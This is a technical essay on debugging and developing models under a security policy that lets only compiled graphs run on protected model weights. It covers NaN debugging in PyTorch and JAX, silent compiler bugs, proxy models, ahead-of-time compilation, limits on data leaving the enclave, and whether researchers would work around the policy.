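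The service can't save the training state at every step, because a trillion-weight model with 16-bit weights and two 32-bit averages per weight has about 10 terabytes of state. If the training step skips bad updates, the service can wait until a fault occurs and then save the undamaged state.

A replay may also fail to reproduce the fault. In a forum post titled *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead")*, a PyTorch user describes NaNs that appeared only in runs on more than 40 eight-GPU machines, and only in one compilation mode. Adding a `print` or an assertion often broke the graph, and the NaNs usually went away. The user was running an older version of PyTorch and couldn't share the code, so the cause is unclear.

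Extra outputs don't break the graph, but they can change the result, because the compiler has to store a value that it might otherwise have merged into a larger operation. An engineer should therefore replay the original graph and confirm that the NaN returns before adding outputs.

### Debugging tools in JAX and PyTorch

JAX has a setting, `jax_debug_nans`, that automates much of this search. It checks the output of each compiled function and, if it finds a NaN, reruns the function one operation at a time until it reaches the source. The rerun can be slow. If the NaN appears only in the compiled version, the program prints a warning and continues.

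A laboratory could build the same feature into the trusted program that runs graphs. The program would automatically rerun a failed step and return only the name of the faulty operation and its line in the source code. Researchers would get most of the benefit without submitting a second graph.

A `print` inside compiled PyTorch code used to break the graph, but PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) describes a print operation that stays in the graph and can print from only selected devices. Other tools log the size of gradients in the backward pass or add printing to every layer. The `@leaf_function` decorator lets any Python function run inside compiled code by hiding its contents from the compiler.

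JAX has a similar print function, and a breakpoint that pauses compiled code and lets the engineer inspect values but not step forward line by line. *Compiled prints and breakpoints* notes that adding either one can change how XLA merges operations, which can change the numbers the engineer is investigating. Tools like these send values to a program on the host, so allowing researchers to use them on the protected machines would again let values cross the boundary.

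JAX's *Debugging runtime values* mentions an experimental alternative for TPUs, in which the researcher attaches a breakpoint label to an operation and a debugger in the compiler acts on the label. The label contains no code, so a gatekeeper could accept it, but the laboratory would still have to control who used the debugger.

Error messages are harder to use in compiled code because they may refer to operations that the researcher never wrote. In one of JAX's examples, a function divides `x` by one plus its square root, and the check on its gradient reports a NaN from a multiplication. The function contains no multiplication, but JAX added one when it built the backward pass. Chex, a library of testing tools for JAX, has assertions that work in compiled functions. According to its documentation, though, a detailed message with the actual tensor values requires an uncompiled run on the same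 inputs, and Chex doesn't provide a tool for that run.

PyTorch's trace logs help connect compiled code to its source. The `TORCH_TRACE` setting logs what the compiler did on each device, and a program called tlparse turns the log into a web page showing the captured graphs, the generated code and the reasons for any recompilation. In the text form of a captured graph, a comment above each operation gives the original file and line. According to PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting*, the log contains all the model's code but none of its weights. A laboratory could therefore let researchers read the log, but would still need to keep it confidential.

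PyTorch can also run only part of the compiler, which separates capture errors from errors in later stages. The engineer runs the same function with each of these settings in turn:

| Setting | What runs |
|---|---|
| `backend="eager"` | Dynamo captures the graph, and ordinary PyTorch operations run it |
| `backend="aot_eager"` | The compiler also builds the backward graph |
| `backend="aot_eager_decomp_partition"` | It also breaks operations into simpler ones and divides up the graph |
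| `backend="inductor"` | It also generates optimized kernels |

If the fault appears with the first setting but not in uncompiled code, Dynamo probably captured the function incorrectly. If it appears only with the last setting, the engineer should look at the generated kernels.

This method fits a graph-only policy fairly well. The protected side can run an approved graph in several ways without another approval. But the comparison with uncompiled Python has to use an unprotected stand-in model, whose scores may stay too small for the gate in layer 61 to overflow.

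PyTorch's minifier is meant to cut a failing graph down to a small example. PyTorch's developers say it now usually doesn't work as expected, probably because they have already fixed the bugs it could isolate.

### Why compiled and eager results differ

A difference between the two versions doesn't prove that either is wrong. One common reason is that a compiler merges operations and rounds less often. The bfloat16 format, which many models use, stores so few digits that above 256 it can represent only even numbers (and above 512, only multiples of four). Consider the calculation (256 + 1) − 256:

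1. Eager code stores the sum in bfloat16, which rounds 257 to 256. The subtraction then gives 0.
2. A merged kernel keeps the sum in a 32-bit format until the end, so the subtraction gives 1.

The compiled result is more accurate here. ezyang calls this extra precision the biggest difference between `torch.compile` and eager PyTorch. A setting makes the compiler round the way eager mode does. JAX also allows extra precision by default.

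The order of addition also affects the result. In bfloat16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Compiled kernels often split a long sum among threads differently from the eager version, and the compiler may choose a matrix-multiplication routine that adds the products in a different order.

Larger differences can come from random numbers. In the forum thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a user found differences of up to 0.43 between the compiled and eager versions. Another participant reproduced the error, but saw only ordinary rounding differences after turning dropout off. The compiled model was probably dropping different values. An engineer comparing two versions should therefore turn off randomness or use the same random numbers in both.

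Compiled code can vary between similar machines. *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs* reports that an image model gave identical results on different machines until the user turned on compilation. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but it suggests that a laboratory should save the compiled program used in a failed step as well as the graph, because a replay from the graph alone might run different kernels.

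### Silent bugs in torch.compile

Sometimes a compiler bug does cause a difference, without an error or warning. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such bugs, starting with 2,542 closed reports from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned `torch.compile`. After removing help requests, crashes, duplicates and cases without a confirmed cause, they had 116 bugs that made a compiled model return wrong results.

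They then ran five existing testing tools on a subset of 77 bugs they could reproduce, and wrote a new tool, AlignGuard, to search for unknown bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs in the study | Found by existing tools | New bugs found by AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: wrong translation of an operation | 44 (38%) | 17 of 33 | 7 |
| Memory: errors about shared or rearranged data | 39 (34%) | 6 of 22 | 12 |
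| Graph: wrong capture or reuse of a graph | 23 (20%) | 0 of 15 | 3 |
| Other | 10 (9%) | 3 of 7 | 1 |
| Total | 116 | 26 of 77 | 23 |

AlignGuard gives a language model the report and fix for an old bug, asks it to work out what triggered the bug, and uses the answer to modify PyTorch's tests. It then looks for tests whose compiled and eager results differ. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 bugs it found, marked 14 as high priority, and had fixed 10 when the paper appeared.

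The largest group, with 25 bugs, involves code that changes a tensor in place when another variable shares its memory. In a related example that AlignGuard found, a function joins `x` to another tensor, swaps two columns in the joined copy and adds `x` to the result. If a row of `x` is `[0, 2]`, the swapped copy is `[2, 0]` and the sum should be `[2, 2]`. The compiled function returned `[4, 0]` because the swap had also changed `x`.

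A graph-only policy would avoid some of these bugs. In one, a model used a counter to step through a list, and the compiler kept reusing an old graph after the counter changed. This mistake is much less likely if every graph receives its state as an input. But only five of the 116 bugs involved reusing a graph.

Other capture bugs would be harder to notice. In four cases, `torch.compile` left out a function that it didn't support. A gatekeeper checks the operations in a graph, so it would approve a graph that was missing one, with no sign of a problem.

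Li and colleagues' counts don't measure how often a training run hits a silent bug, and their method excluded bugs that nobody could explain. But these bugs can be serious. One that they cite stopped the language model OLMo from converging. Wrong results from `torch.compile` accounted for 57 of the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in one year.

Finding these bugs usually requires a comparison with eager code. msProbe, a program in the MindStudio development toolkit, makes this comparison. One of its modes copies the whole model to run both versions, so it doesn't work on models sharded with FSDP2. MindStudio recommends the other mode for training. Under a graph-only policy, a trusted program could compare an approved graph's compiled and uncompiled results, but it would miss any error that was already in the graph.

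### What compilation time does to a search

According to PyTorch's documentation, a first compilation typically takes seconds to minutes for common models and 30 minutes to a few hours for larger ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because the documentation doesn't name the larger models or give individual measurements. Small models take much less time, as in the TorchTitan reinforcement-learning test.

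The effect on debugging depends on how many times the engineer has to change the graph. If finding a fault takes 15 attempts, the engineer waits half an hour in total when each attempt takes two minutes, but five hours when each takes 20. With the longer wait, a problem that would have taken a morning can run into the next day.

The engineer can reduce the number of attempts by testing more possible causes in each one. If the engineer tests three causes with every graph instead of one, 15 attempts become five and, at 20 minutes per attempt, the total wait falls from 300 minutes to 100. This works only when the engineer can list the likely causes in advance.

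Compilation may also tie up expensive hardware. By default, `torch.compile` runs on the same cluster as the training job, and the GPUs can't do other work until it finishes. On 1,000 GPUs, one 20-minute compilation uses 333 GPU-hours, and 15 compilations use 5,000. Compiling elsewhere would save most of those GPU-hours, but the engineer would still have to wait.

The laboratory can usually skip compilation when debugging a single failed step, as it can for one-off interpretability experiments. This won't work for faults that occur only in compiled code, so those are likely to remain the slowest to investigate.

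### What a saved graph makes easier

Graphs are also easier to save, compare and rerun than eager code. An eager training step may depend on global variables, the history of Python objects, and callbacks that run when a gradient arrives, so saving the weights and the batch may not be enough to reproduce it. If a graph takes all its state as inputs, an engineer can save the graph and those inputs and replay the same computation weeks later.

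That would help the engineer check whether the machine was faulty, a possibility left out of the example. Damaged hardware can also produce a NaN on a single machine. The engineer can run the saved graph, compiled program and inputs on another machine to see whether the NaN recurs. In this case it would, which suggests that the problem is in the model.

Recent versions of PyTorch make such comparisons more reliable. Version 2.10 has a setting that makes two compilations of the same code perform exactly the same operations (PyTorch, 2026). The release also improved DebugMode, a tool that can attach a hash (a short fingerprint of a tensor's values) to the inputs and outputs of each operation. An engineer can run two versions of a model on the same input and look for the first operation where the hashes differ, which is often the one responsible.

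Comparing hashes works best when two runs should agree to the last bit, as when the same compiled program runs on two machines. It is less useful for comparing compiled and eager code, because harmless rounding differences change the hashes almost immediately and merged kernels never produce some of the intermediate tensors.

The laboratory should also compare the hashes on the protected side and return only the name of the first operation that differs. Releasing the hashes could expose weights, because a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values. A researcher who could request the hash of a single weight could hash every possible value until one matched.

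Once the engineer has fixed the gate, the saved inputs from step 40,000 can serve as a permanent test. The trusted service can run the corrected graph on them before training resumes, and again whenever the laboratory upgrades its compiler.

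## Developing on a proxy model and promoting the graph

The faulty gate in layer 61 began as a few lines of code that somebody wrote and tested elsewhere. Under a graph-only policy, most development has to happen on a proxy model, an unprotected stand-in for the protected one. Researchers can debug the proxy's code in eager mode. Once the code works, they promote it by tracing it at the protected model's full size and sending the graph to the machines that hold the weights.

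The SL5 draft (Thiergart et al.) allows lower-risk models to run outside the weight enclaves, on the wider isolated network, and this could include a proxy model. The proxy should probably stay on that network, because the draft also lists AI research and software among the assets to protect, and a proxy's code usually reveals the design of the real model.

### The order of work

1. Write and debug the code eagerly on the proxy.
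2. Trace the full-size configuration with fake tensors.
3. Compile the result for the protected machines.
4. Compile the proxy's own training step too, and compare its results with the eager ones.
5. Submit the full-size graph for checking and signing.
6. Run it on the protected weights.
7. Return a limited set of outputs.

The first four steps happen outside the enclave, where researchers can read complete error messages and try again immediately. A fault that gets past these steps takes much more work to fix, because the researcher has to investigate it through limited outputs. The compilation in step 3 only checks whether the program fits on the target machines, so the protected side should compile the approved graph again itself.

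### Why tracing needs shapes but not weights

Multiplying an 8 by 4 tensor by a 4 by 16 tensor gives an 8 by 16 tensor, whatever numbers they contain. Most operations in a neural network work this way, so a tracer can calculate the shape of each result from the shapes of the inputs. The weights are inputs to the graph, so the same graph can run first on random weights and later on protected ones.

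PyTorch's *Fake tensor* (2023) describes a fake tensor as a real tensor except that it has no data. When code multiplies two fake tensors, PyTorch runs a meta kernel, which creates an output of the right shape and number type without doing the arithmetic. Code that creates new tensors also gets fake ones, so a researcher can build the full-size model on an ordinary computer. A trillion 16-bit weights would need 2 terabytes of memory, but the fake tensors that represent them need very little.

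In JAX, the researcher passes a description of each array to the tracer. This code traces the two-layer training step from the JAX section without any weights:

```python
S, f32 = jax.ShapeDtypeStruct, jnp.float32
weights = {"W1": S((3, 5), f32), "W2": S((5, 1), f32)}

traced = train_step.trace(
    weights, weights, jax.random.key(0),       # momentum has the same shapes
    S((4, 3), f32), S((4, 1), f32), S((), f32))
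print(traced.jaxpr)                            # the recorded operations
compiled = traced.lower().compile()
```

Some code needs real values. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* gives the example of a function that doubles a static argument. With the argument set to 7, the program contains the constant 14. A static setting left over from the proxy, such as its number of layers, would end up in the full-size graph the same way. Tensor sizes can also depend on the weights. For example, a pruning method that keeps only the weights above a threshold produces a tensor of unknown size, which needs padding or a symbolic size.

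Fake tensors can also fail on an operation that has no meta kernel. If PyTorch can't break the operation into simpler ones, it may run it on real tensors full of zeros to find the output shape. This can crash the program, so PyTorch doesn't do it by default for custom operations. A lab therefore has to write a shape function for each of its hand-written kernels. If a shape function is wrong, the trace may succeed and the error may appear only when the real kernel runs, so the lab should run every kernel on the proxy and check its output shape.

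Tracing a large model can take a while, even though it does no arithmetic. According to PyTorch, fake tensors are "pretty slow in practice", especially with symbolic sizes, because Python code handles each operation.

### Ahead-of-time compilation in JAX and MaxText

Ahead-of-time compilation means compiling a function, often on another machine, before the program first calls it. In JAX, tracing, lowering to StableHLO, compiling and running are separate calls, as in the code above. JAX can often estimate a compiled function's arithmetic and memory use, but it doesn't guarantee that these estimates will be available or consistent. If a caller later passes an array of the wrong shape or number type, JAX raises an error that lists each mismatch.

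MaxText applies this to whole clusters. According to its *Features and diagnostics*, one machine without any TPUs can compile the training step of a 16-billion-parameter model for two 256-chip TPU pods. If the batch is too large for the chips' memory, the compiler gives the same out-of-memory error as it would on the real hardware. A researcher could therefore find the largest batch that fits in memory without using the cluster.

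GPUs are less convenient because the compiling machine needs a GPU of the same type as the cluster's, although one machine can compile for many. A laboratory that trains on GPUs would have to keep at least one matching machine outside the enclave.

MaxText can save the compiled step and load it on every machine in the cluster. What happens when the run's settings differ from the compiled ones depends on the setting:

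| Difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Batch size or model size | An error that gives the expected shapes |
| Type or number of chips | An error about matching the devices |
| Learning rate or number of steps | The compiled schedule stays in force |
| Optimizer settings such as Adam's decay rates | The new values take effect |
| Compiler flags or version of the TPU library | The run probably continues without an error, but MaxText doesn't guarantee its behaviour |

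The learning rate is the easiest of these to get wrong. A researcher who changes it only in the command that starts the run would presumably train with the old schedule and see no warning. Passing the rate in as an input, as in the earlier outer loop, avoids this.

### Precompilation in PyTorch

PyTorch's version is precompilation, the compile-once method its developers presented in their April 2026 keynote. The keynote's example takes two commands. The first starts one process and specifies that the real job will split the data four ways and the matrix operations two ways. The second starts training on eight GPUs, with the same settings and the folder that holds the compiled step. The example uses a small debugging version of Llama 3, the only model family the preview supported. PyTorch called the work "still quite early" and planned to add more models.

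Coverage has probably grown since then, but the published evidence is about tracing rather than precompiling. GraphTrainer could trace a full DeepSeek-V3 step by July, which is necessary but not sufficient for precompiling it. In May, PyTorch still listed compiling once for a multi-node job as future work for its reinforcement-learning trainer. JAX appears to be well ahead, since MaxText's documentation describes compiling for hundreds of chips as a routine procedure.

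PyTorch has also added two more general tools. PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) describes an experimental function, `aot_compile`, that compiles the forward and backward passes and saves them to a file. It raises an error at any graph break, and can compile for a different type of device by tracing with fake tensors. For sharded models, its `compile_on_one_rank` setting matters to a gatekeeper because it keeps each GPU's position in the mesh symbolic, so all GPUs can use the same graph. By default, the position becomes a constant in each GPU's graph, and a job on 1,000 GPUs could produce 1,000 slightly different graphs.

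The other tool, `torch.compiler.precompile`, appears in PyTorch's *torch.compiler API reference* (2023, last updated July 2026). It turns the model's parameters into graph inputs, so the saved result contains no weights and the caller supplies the model at runtime. It also raises an error if the trace would store a tensor as a constant, which protects against the mistake described in the JAX section, where a submitted graph contains the proxy's weights.

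With both tools, the optimizer still runs in the usual Python training loop. A policy that allows only graphs would need either a separate graph for the optimizer or a tracer such as GraphTrainer that records the whole training step.

A gatekeeper cannot safely accept any of these saved files from an untrusted researcher. `precompile` returns its result as Python source code, which PyTorch executes on loading, and PyTorch warns users to load only files they trust. MaxText's example saves the compiled step as a pickle, a Python file format that can run arbitrary code when loaded. MaxText's *At scale with XPK* describes the usual workflow, which puts the compiled step into a container image for the training job.

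The traced graph should cross the boundary as StableHLO or a restricted form of FX, and the researcher's own compiled copy should stay outside. A trusted machine can then compile the graph and sign the resulting code.

A graph can also help a team estimate performance before it reserves any machines. *Flint* (2026) takes the FX graph from PyTorch's compiler and converts it into a format for exploring distributed designs without a cluster. Such estimates are useful for choosing among layouts but don't show whether the computation's results are correct.

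### Choosing a proxy

| Proxy | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small model of the same design | Wrong formulas, missing gradients, code that the tracer can't record | Memory limits, slow communication, values that grow late in training |
| Full-size model with random weights | Memory limits, sharding errors, kernels that fail at real sizes | Anything that depends on what the model has learned |
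| Older released model | Overflow at realistic values, faulty text generation, probes that don't work | Errors in layers it lacks, behaviour new to the latest model |

A small model suits daily work because it starts in seconds and can train far enough to show whether the loss falls. It is usually better to shrink the model by cutting layers than by cutting width, because some bugs appear only in wide layers. For example, a hand-written kernel might add up one number per column, keeping the running total in bfloat16. If every number is 1, the kernel correctly returns 128 for a model 128 columns wide, but for one 8,192 columns wide it returns 256, because 256 plus 1 rounds back down to 256.

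A four-layer proxy model can keep the full width and still fit on an 80 GB GPU. The number of weights in a standard transformer layer is about 12 times the square of its width, or 805 million at a width of 8,192, so four layers have 3.2 billion. With gradients and Adam's two averages, they take 39 GB, which leaves room for activations.

A team can use a full-size model with random weights to check whether the sharding works and how long each step takes, which a shallow model can't show. Testing at full size needs about as much hardware as the real model. For a trillion weights, the weights, gradients and averages alone take 12 terabytes, which fills the memory of 150 GPUs with 80 GB each. A team would probably do this only before large runs.

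A proxy model's timings can also be too optimistic. A router with random weights may spread tokens fairly evenly, whereas a trained one can favour a few experts. Such uneven routing slowed AMD's dropless DeepSeek-V3 runs on real text.

Random weights are almost useless for testing reinforcement learning. The model outputs gibberish, so every answer fails and gets the same reward. The advantages are then all zero, and a loss with the wrong sign looks the same as a correct one. Interpretability research has a similar problem, since a randomly initialized model has learned nothing that a probe could detect.

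An older released model, either the laboratory's own or someone else's open-weight model, solves this because it has learned to write. It also has realistic activations. But researchers often want to test a new kind of layer that the older model lacks. Adding the layer and training briefly gives a partial test.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied two problems seen in large training runs: attention scores that grow too large, and output scores that drift away from the log probabilities. Both also appeared in small models trained at high learning rates, and the remedies used at large scale worked there too. A proxy that trains smoothly at a deliberately high learning rate as well as its normal one is therefore stronger evidence that the large model will train stably than a proxy tested only at its normal rate.

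This method works for problems that somebody already suspects. The 32-billion-parameter JAX run developed persistent loss spikes only after about 70,000 steps, far longer than most teams would train a proxy. The overflow in layer 61 also appeared only after 39,999 good steps, but a simple stress test would have exposed it. For example, if the proxy's largest score is 3, multiplying the scores by 30 raises it to 90, and the exponential overflows immediately. Teams could run such tests on every new operation that uses exponentials, division or square roots.

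### Dummy data in research on confidential records

Researchers who study confidential records have worked in a similar way for years. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for English health records, researchers write their analysis against dummy data. The platform then runs the code on real patient records, and trained staff check the results before release. Researchers have used it for large COVID-19 studies. PySyft, an open-source library, lets a data owner offer a mock dataset alongside the private one, so an outside researcher can test a program before asking the owner to run it on the private data.

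SafeInsights, a project for research on student data, documents the arrangement in detail. It requires learning platforms to provide simulated student data and an environment where researchers can develop studies offline. A researcher uploads code, which the project's software builds into a container on top of software that the data's owner has approved. The container runs inside a secure enclave with read-only access to the data and no outside connection. A separate program encrypts the results and sends them to the data's owner for review.

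The researcher's code in these systems is an ordinary program. SafeInsights' own test file, for example, is a script in the statistics language R. The systems rely on isolation, which SafeInsights checks automatically at least once a week, and on people who check the results. They therefore support the idea of developing on a stand-in but provide little evidence about graphs.

Error messages are a weak point. An error message from the real data may include a student's record, but a researcher who receives no message can't fix the program. SafeInsights' requirements for its enclaves mention only "some future requirement around error messages". Its guide also doesn't report how many studies fail on the real data after working on the simulated data, which is the figure a laboratory would most want.

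A laboratory has two advantages over a statistician working with synthetic records. Its graphs can return errors from a fixed list, such as "not a number in layer 61", that contain no weights. It can also give its proxy model exactly the right shapes, whereas real records may contain a missing date or an unexpected category that the synthetic ones lack. But realistic values are harder to produce for a model, because realistic weights come only from training, while a statistician can invent a plausible table of students.

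Output checking would also have to be much faster. A study of patient records might need a few rounds of review, and people can read its tables and charts, but a researcher training a model may need hundreds of results in a day.

### From four layers to a hundred

Suppose a laboratory has a protected model with 100 layers, each 8,192 columns wide, and about 80 billion weights. A researcher wants to add a gate to every layer and continue training. The gate uses one new vector, `g`, which all the layers share:

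```python
def gated_block(g, block_weights, h):
    return block(block_weights, h) * 2 * jax.nn.sigmoid(h * g)
```

If `g` starts at zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the gate multiplies everything by 1, so the model initially behaves as before. The proxy has four layers of the same width. The table lists one likely fault at each step of the promotion.

| Step | Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
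| Eager work on the proxy | The code converts `g` to ordinary numbers, so it gets no gradient | `g` is still zero after a hundred steps |
| Full-size trace | A loop still runs over four layers | The graph has about 200 forward operations instead of 5,000 |
| Compilation | The gate's stored values don't fit in memory | Out-of-memory error |
| Comparison on the proxy | The compiler translates an operation wrongly | One gradient differs far more than rounding explains |
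| Checking and signing | The code reads `g` from a global variable | The graph contains an unexpected constant of 8,192 numbers |
| Run on the protected weights | The saved model has no `g` | The trusted service reports a missing tensor |
| Return of outputs | The graph returns only the loss | The researcher can't tell what the gate is doing |

The memory fault shows that a full-size model may run out of memory even when its proxy fits easily. For the backward pass, the step stores the sigmoid's result for every token, which takes 268 MB per layer with 16,384 tokens per GPU and 16-bit numbers. Four layers need 1.1 GB, which the researcher would hardly notice, but a hundred need 27 GB. If the original model left only 20 GB free, the full-size compilation fails. Recomputing the values in the backward pass would avoid this failure.

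To learn how much difference to expect between compiled and eager gradients, the researcher can compile the proxy without the gate and measure the difference there. If the largest difference is 0.2% without the gate and 6% with it, the new code needs investigation. A match on the proxy doesn't guarantee that the full-size graph is correct, because the compiler may merge operations differently when there are a hundred layers.

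The constant is a more dangerous fault because the graph would still run, but it would use the proxy's trained `g` and never update it. A gatekeeper can catch this by listing every constant in the graph and rejecting any above a certain size unless the researcher has declared it.

To fix the missing tensor, the researcher submits a small graph that creates 8,192 zeros, and the trusted service stores them with the other weights. The first training step then provides a strong test that needs only one number, the loss. Because the gate has no effect at first, the loss should match the original model's on the same batch, say 1.84. If it is near 11.8, the model is assigning nearly equal probability to each of its 131,000 possible tokens, and the service has probably put some of the weights in the wrong places. A proxy with random weights couldn't reveal this fault, because swapping random layers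 leaves the loss about the same.

The last fault takes the longest to notice. Suppose the loss matches on the first step but starts rising after 500 steps. To find out whether the gate is closing in some layers, the researcher has to submit another graph that returns the gate's average value for each layer. The averages add only 100 numbers per step, so it would have been sensible to include them from the start.

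Returning every gate value would be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit the data leaving an enclave, so that copying the model would take too long to be practical. The 80 billion weights occupy 161 GB. If the laboratory wants copying them to take at least a year, everyone who uses the enclave must share a limit of about 5 kilobytes per second, or 440 MB a day. At that rate, one GPU's gate values from a single step would take two months to send out. The draft recommends processing such data inside the enclave and sending out only a summary, here the 100 averages.

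## Judging whether researchers would bypass the policy

The researcher with the new gate could eventually get every answer, but a colleague with an unprotected model could get the same answers sooner with a few `print` statements. If enough researchers run into this difference often enough, their teams may weaken the policy by asking for exemptions, moving work to less protected models, or pressing managers to relax the rule until it covers very little.

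Researchers can bypass the policy without breaking any rules. For example, a team with a deadline could get two weeks of direct access, then ask for more when the two weeks are over. Moving work to other models is even harder to judge, because researchers are supposed to develop on proxies under the policy. This undermines the policy only if the proxies improve until they are nearly as valuable to a thief as the protected model.

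No laboratory is known to have tried a graph-only policy, so the evidence comes from people who faced something similar.

### TensorFlow's graphs and the move to PyTorch

The first version of TensorFlow normally ran programs as graphs. If a programmer set `a` to 5 and `b` to 6, the line `c = a * b` only added a multiplication to the graph, so printing `c` on the next line didn't show 30. To get the number, the programmer had to open a session and run the graph. PyTorch computed 30 as soon as it ran the multiplication line.

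The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* counted papers at large research conferences that mentioned either TensorFlow or PyTorch, but not both. It excluded papers by anyone at Google or Facebook, the companies behind the two libraries.

| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
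| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (machine learning) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |
| Total | 167 | 588 | 278 | 285 |

PyTorch's share of these papers rose from 38% to 67% in a year. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic*, which counted a larger set of papers, found PyTorch and TensorFlow about level in the first half of 2019, with mentions of PyTorch up 194% from a year earlier. TensorFlow's developers had announced that eager execution would be the default in version 2. By January 2020, OpenAI was adopting PyTorch, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020).

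It is tempting to conclude that researchers won't put up with graphs, but the figures don't quite show that. The number of TensorFlow papers hardly changed, so much of PyTorch's growth may have come from people who had never used TensorFlow. There are also other explanations for its popularity. Easy debugging is only one of the reasons that The Gradient gives. TensorFlow had replaced its programming interface several times, PyTorch seemed about as fast, and once most researchers used PyTorch, their collaborators had a reason to use it too. (The article's author, Horace He, had just been an intern on PyTorch's compiler team, though he says he wrote it independently.)

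Companies, unlike researchers, favored TensorFlow. In a 2019 survey of software developers cited by KDnuggets, 10.3% used TensorFlow and 3.3% used PyTorch or its predecessor. The Gradient attributes this partly to inertia and partly to requirements that researchers didn't have, such as running models on phones and servers without Python. Speed also mattered more to companies, because a 10% speedup could save a company millions but would barely be noticeable to a researcher with a few GPUs.

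The engineers who run a frontier laboratory's largest training jobs have much in common with those companies, while the people there who try out new ideas are more like the conference authors. I therefore expect much of the pressure on a graph-only policy to come from the people trying out new ideas.

The comparison with early TensorFlow also somewhat overstates how hard the policy would be to work under. Early TensorFlow users had to build graphs by hand and debug them through sessions. Under a graph-only policy, researchers would write ordinary Python and debug it eagerly on a proxy, so TensorFlow 2 is a closer match.

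### Code that developers took back out of the graph

In that version, a programmer adds one line, `@tf.function`, above a function to run it as a graph. *AutoGraph* (2018) describes the conversion tool behind it, meant to combine the convenience of eager code with the speed of graphs.

In *Challenges in Migrating Imperative Deep Learning Programs to Graph Execution*, Castro Vélez, Khatchadourian and colleagues (2022) studied graph execution in 250 open-source projects totalling 19.7 million lines of code. They read 470 code changes and 446 issue reports by hand and found 280 problems involving `tf.function`.

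| Problem | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 111 | TensorFlow traced the function again for every new input shape |
| Misuse | 53 | The programmer marked a function that was already inside a graph |
| Incompatible code | 49 | The function used a Python feature that graphs don't support |
| Bug in TensorFlow | 22 | A program had to restart after each image |
| Other or unknown | 45 | The graph made the code hard to debug |

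In at least 23 cases, developers fixed the problem by deleting the `@tf.function` line. Eight of these were performance problems. The other 15 involved misuse, for which deletion was the most common fix. In seven of those 15, the line was redundant, so removing it did no harm. In another seven, the developers were confused about how to use it and gave up on running the function as a graph.

Developers on one project removed the line because a test kept failing at random. They knew the code would be slower but decided that stability mattered more. Elsewhere in the same project, a developer removed the line to make debugging easier, and it was still missing from the latest version of the file. Castro Vélez and colleagues suspect that the developer forgot to restore it. Exemptions from a security policy could easily last too long for the same reason.

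We can't use the study to estimate how often conversion to graphs fails, because it leaves out code that worked. Developers also moved code into graphs, and in 61 of the 111 performance cases the fix was to add `tf.function`. They used graphs only where graphs helped, and they lost only some speed by dropping them elsewhere. Under a strict policy, dropping the graph would mean losing access to the weights.

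Later researchers have tried to make the conversion easier. *Terra* (2022) reports that AutoGraph failed on five test programs because they called outside libraries, changed Python objects or needed a tensor's value during conversion. Terra instead executes the Python program and the graph together, and was up to 1.73 times as fast as eager execution. A strict policy would rule out this approach for code that needs values from the protected model. *Speculative Automated Refactoring of Imperative Deep Learning Programs to Graph Execution* (Khatchadourian and Castro Vélez, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites the code automatically, which is more useful to a laboratory.

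### How much inconvenience people accept

Research on security in ordinary workplaces suggests that people judge a rule together with all the others they have to follow. In 2008, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham introduced the idea of a compliance budget, the limited amount of effort employees will put into security for their employer's sake. When the rules require more than that, employees become much less willing to comply.

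A graph-only policy would be one of many security measures that researchers have to tolerate. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues also call for a network without any outside connections, which researchers could use only from specially built rooms with two-person rules for access. Researchers who already work under those restrictions may have little patience left for a rejected graph. A trial in an ordinary office would probably make the policy look more tolerable than it would be alongside the other measures.

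In 2014, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse described a related pattern they called shadow security. Employees who care about security but find the official rule unworkable devise their own substitute without telling the security staff. At a laboratory, a team that couldn't get quick answers from the protected model might keep improving its own unprotected one, believing this was the safe choice. The security staff would see fewer requests for exemptions and might think the policy was working.

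Both ideas come from interviews with employees of large organisations, and I know of no similar research on AI laboratories. Many of the rules those employees faced were also easy to ignore, but a signature check on an accelerator is not.

### Google's return to eager PyTorch

Google's developers have long used JAX, while most developers elsewhere use PyTorch. Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, from December 2025, reports that this mismatch had slowed sales of Google's TPU chips because customers needed a lot of extra engineering to make their PyTorch code run well on them.

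Google's older tool for running PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, had been available since 2020 and collected operations into graphs before running them. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its problems: programmers had to change their code to mark the parts to compile, compilation was very slow, and there was no proper eager mode. PyTorch/XLA also required every machine to run the same code. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), PyTorch programs often break that rule in small ways, for instance by having one machine do extra logging.

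The replacement, TorchTPU, is a joint project with Meta that began in mid-2025 and became open source in October 2026. Simpson calls eager execution "a top priority" for it. So Google, which trains its own frontier models with a graph compiler, decided that outside customers wouldn't accept graphs alone.

That is fairly good evidence about people who have a choice. Google's customers can buy Nvidia's chips instead, but a laboratory's researchers can't get the protected weights anywhere else.

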